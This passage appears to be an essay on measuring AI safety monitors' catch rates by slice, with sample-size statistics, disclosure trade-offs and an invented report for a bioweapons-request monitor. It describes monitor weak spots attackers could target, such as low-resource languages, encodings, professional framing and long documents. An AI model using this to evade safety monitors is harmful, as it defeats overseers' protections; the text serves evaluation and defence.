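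All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent, and prompts often aren't. Anthropic's 99.7% block rate for Claude Opus 4 came from 10,000 prompts, but those prompts were versions of 25 questions. If $m$ prompts come from each question and the results of two prompts from the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

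independent prompts. With 400 prompts per question and a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 prompts are worth about 244. More versions of the same questions would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ could never exceed 250. The developer would need more questions.

Estimating an overall score takes far fewer tests than estimating a score for each slice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to recover the full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. This works because a model's answers to a few well-chosen questions predict its answers to the rest. That prediction fails on a weak slice, and ten questions can't include one from each of 20 slices. But a developer who runs fewer tests for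 the overall score could use the time saved to test the slices.

### Retesting the worst slice

Testing again on new prompts corrects for slices that look weak by chance. The developer uses one set of data to choose the slices that look weak and another to measure them. If a slice with a true catch rate of 95% showed 87.5% by bad luck, its result on the new set will average 95%. With 200 new prompts, a result of 95% has a confidence interval of about 91% to 97%, and a result of 85% has one of about 79% to 89%, so the developer can tell an unlucky slice from a weak one.

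The new prompts must be new requests, not rewordings of the old ones, and someone must be able to decide whether a prompt belongs to the slice without knowing whether the monitor caught it. That decision is hard when a discovery algorithm produced the slice and its only definition is a region in the embedding. The new prompts must also be ones that neither the monitor nor its developers have seen, so part of every slice should stay private from the start.

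When fresh prompts are scarce, the developer can borrow information from the other slices. A common method pulls each slice's rate towards the overall rate $C$, and pulls harder when the slice has few tests. If the monitor caught $x$ of $n$ prompts in the slice, the adjusted rate is

$$\frac{x + kC}{n + k},$$

where $k$ is large if the slices generally resemble one another and small if they vary a lot. With $C = 95\%$ and $k = 60$, a slice with 35 catches in 40 tests moves from 87.5% to 92%. With 175 catches in 200 tests it would move only to 89%, because the larger sample is stronger evidence of a real gap.

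Over many slices, the adjusted rates are usually closer to the truth than the raw ones. But the error is largest for exceptional slices, which are the ones an attacker would target. For example, the invented monitor caught 5 of 20 prompts in a rare language. With the same $C$ and $k$, the adjusted rate would be 77.5% instead of 25%. A real analysis that included this slice would choose a smaller $k$, but the adjustment would still move the rate in the wrong direction. Adjusted rates are a sensible guide to which slices to retest, but they should not replace the raw counts in a published table.

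### Who should see the weak slices

Buyers can use a table of catch rates by slice to judge whether a monitor suits their users, and regulators can use it to see where the protection is thin. An attacker can also use it to choose where to start, and it helps him more when the weak slice is hard to find. In the earlier example with thirty slices, knowing the weak one would raise his chance of succeeding before his third flag from about 10% to 98.4%. With only three slices, he could try each of them, so knowing the weak one would help him much less.

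Ngan and colleagues at NIST had planned not to name any of the types of fake in their test, so that developers would not tune their detectors to it. After seeing the results, they named the types that several developers' detectors caught reliably and identified the rest only by number. Readers can see that the best detector missed 62% of Type 4 fakes in the evasion test, but not what Type 4 is. Developers received a report card for each detector they had submitted.

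Hiding the name works less well for a buyer, who can't judge whether "Type 4" matters to him. For languages it would be nearly useless, because a company in Ethiopia needs to know about Amharic. It also gives little protection there, since anyone can test a few dozen languages in an afternoon. Withholding the name makes most sense for a specific disguise that is hard to guess, and only until the developer has fixed the gap. Without a deadline, a developer could use security as an excuse to hide poor results indefinitely.

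Anthropic keeps some details private and lets outsiders check them. The public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap omits some information about current protections to avoid informing attackers, but its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company receive the whole text. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Readers then rely on METR's judgement that the unpublished evidence supports its conclusions, which is better than relying on the developer alone.

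### What the guidance asks for

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is part of a series by an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI. It says evaluators should report the test's purpose, methods and data, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should also say whether the test imitates a single try or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. Its example of uncertainty is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%.

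ISED recommends that evaluators be transparent by default but withhold dangerous test questions, details of successful attacks, and enough of the test data to keep developers from training on it. The public gets results and a general description, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material, and the developer gets details of the vulnerabilities. ISED does not recommend reporting results by subgroup, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still publish only a pooled rate.

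Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) treats a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. A catch rate that gives every miss equal weight ignores severity. The guidance also separates users who ask for something harmful from users who mean no harm but ask about something risky, such as the right dose of a drug. Another reason to put these groups in different slices is that someone asking about a dose isn't trying to evade anything, so the average rate for similar questions is a fair guide to what that person will encounter. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* adds that evaluators should define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and should count unnecessary refusals as failures alongside harmful answers.

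Rules may eventually require developers to report more. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test for a set list of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Such an agency could receive the full table of slices while the public received a shorter one.

Many readers will still want one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether models keep refusing under common attack techniques. The index measures models' refusals and is meant to help people choose a model. Pooling the results is reasonable for that purpose because every model faces the same tests, but a buyer with unusual users or a dangerous product also needs the score on each evaluation.

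### A specimen report

The tables below show what a report might look like for an invented monitor that screens requests about biological weapons. The developer chose the five slices in advance and wrote 600 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts for each, all of them separate requests. The intervals are at the 99% level, which keeps the chance that any of the five is wrong to about 5% at most.

| Slice | Share of expected harmful traffic | Caught | Catch rate (interval) | Harmless prompts flagged | In the public version |
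|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 80% | 597 of 600 | 99.5% (98.0–99.9%) | 0.1% | Named |
| Long documents | 10% | 546 of 600 | 91.0% (87.5–93.6%) | 0.4% | Named |
| Professional framing | 7% | 480 of 600 | 80.0% (75.5–83.9%) | 1.5% | Named |
| Low-resource language | 2% | 168 of 600 | 28.0% (23.5–32.9%) | 2.0% | Named |
| One type of encoding | 1% | 600 of 600 | 100% (98.9–100%) | 85% | Unnamed for 90 days |

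| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pooled catch rate | 95.9% on the expected mix of harmful traffic |
| Worst-slice catch rate | 28.0%, measured on new prompts after a first test had suggested a gap |
| Threshold | Set to flag 0.1% of ordinary traffic, and the same for every slice |
| Labels | Two people checked 100 of the automatic judge's verdicts in each slice |
| Channels | A known harmful prompt raised a flag in all 14 channels |
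| Search for other gaps | Four testers, 200 hours in total; first success after 35 hours, with a disguise outside the five slices |
| Reserved data | 200 further prompts per slice, held by an outside evaluator |

The 100% catch rate in the last slice overstates how well the monitor detects attacks, because the monitor also flags 85% of harmless prompts in that encoding and is probably reacting to the format. The developer might not name the encoding because an attacker could then look for a close variant that the monitor doesn't flag.

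The result of the search belongs in the report even though it fits none of the slices. Once the developer knows of the new disguise, he can write 600 prompts that use it and add a sixth row. He should keep the original five rows and their definitions in the next report, so that readers can tell whether a higher worst-slice rate came from a better monitor or from a different set of slices.
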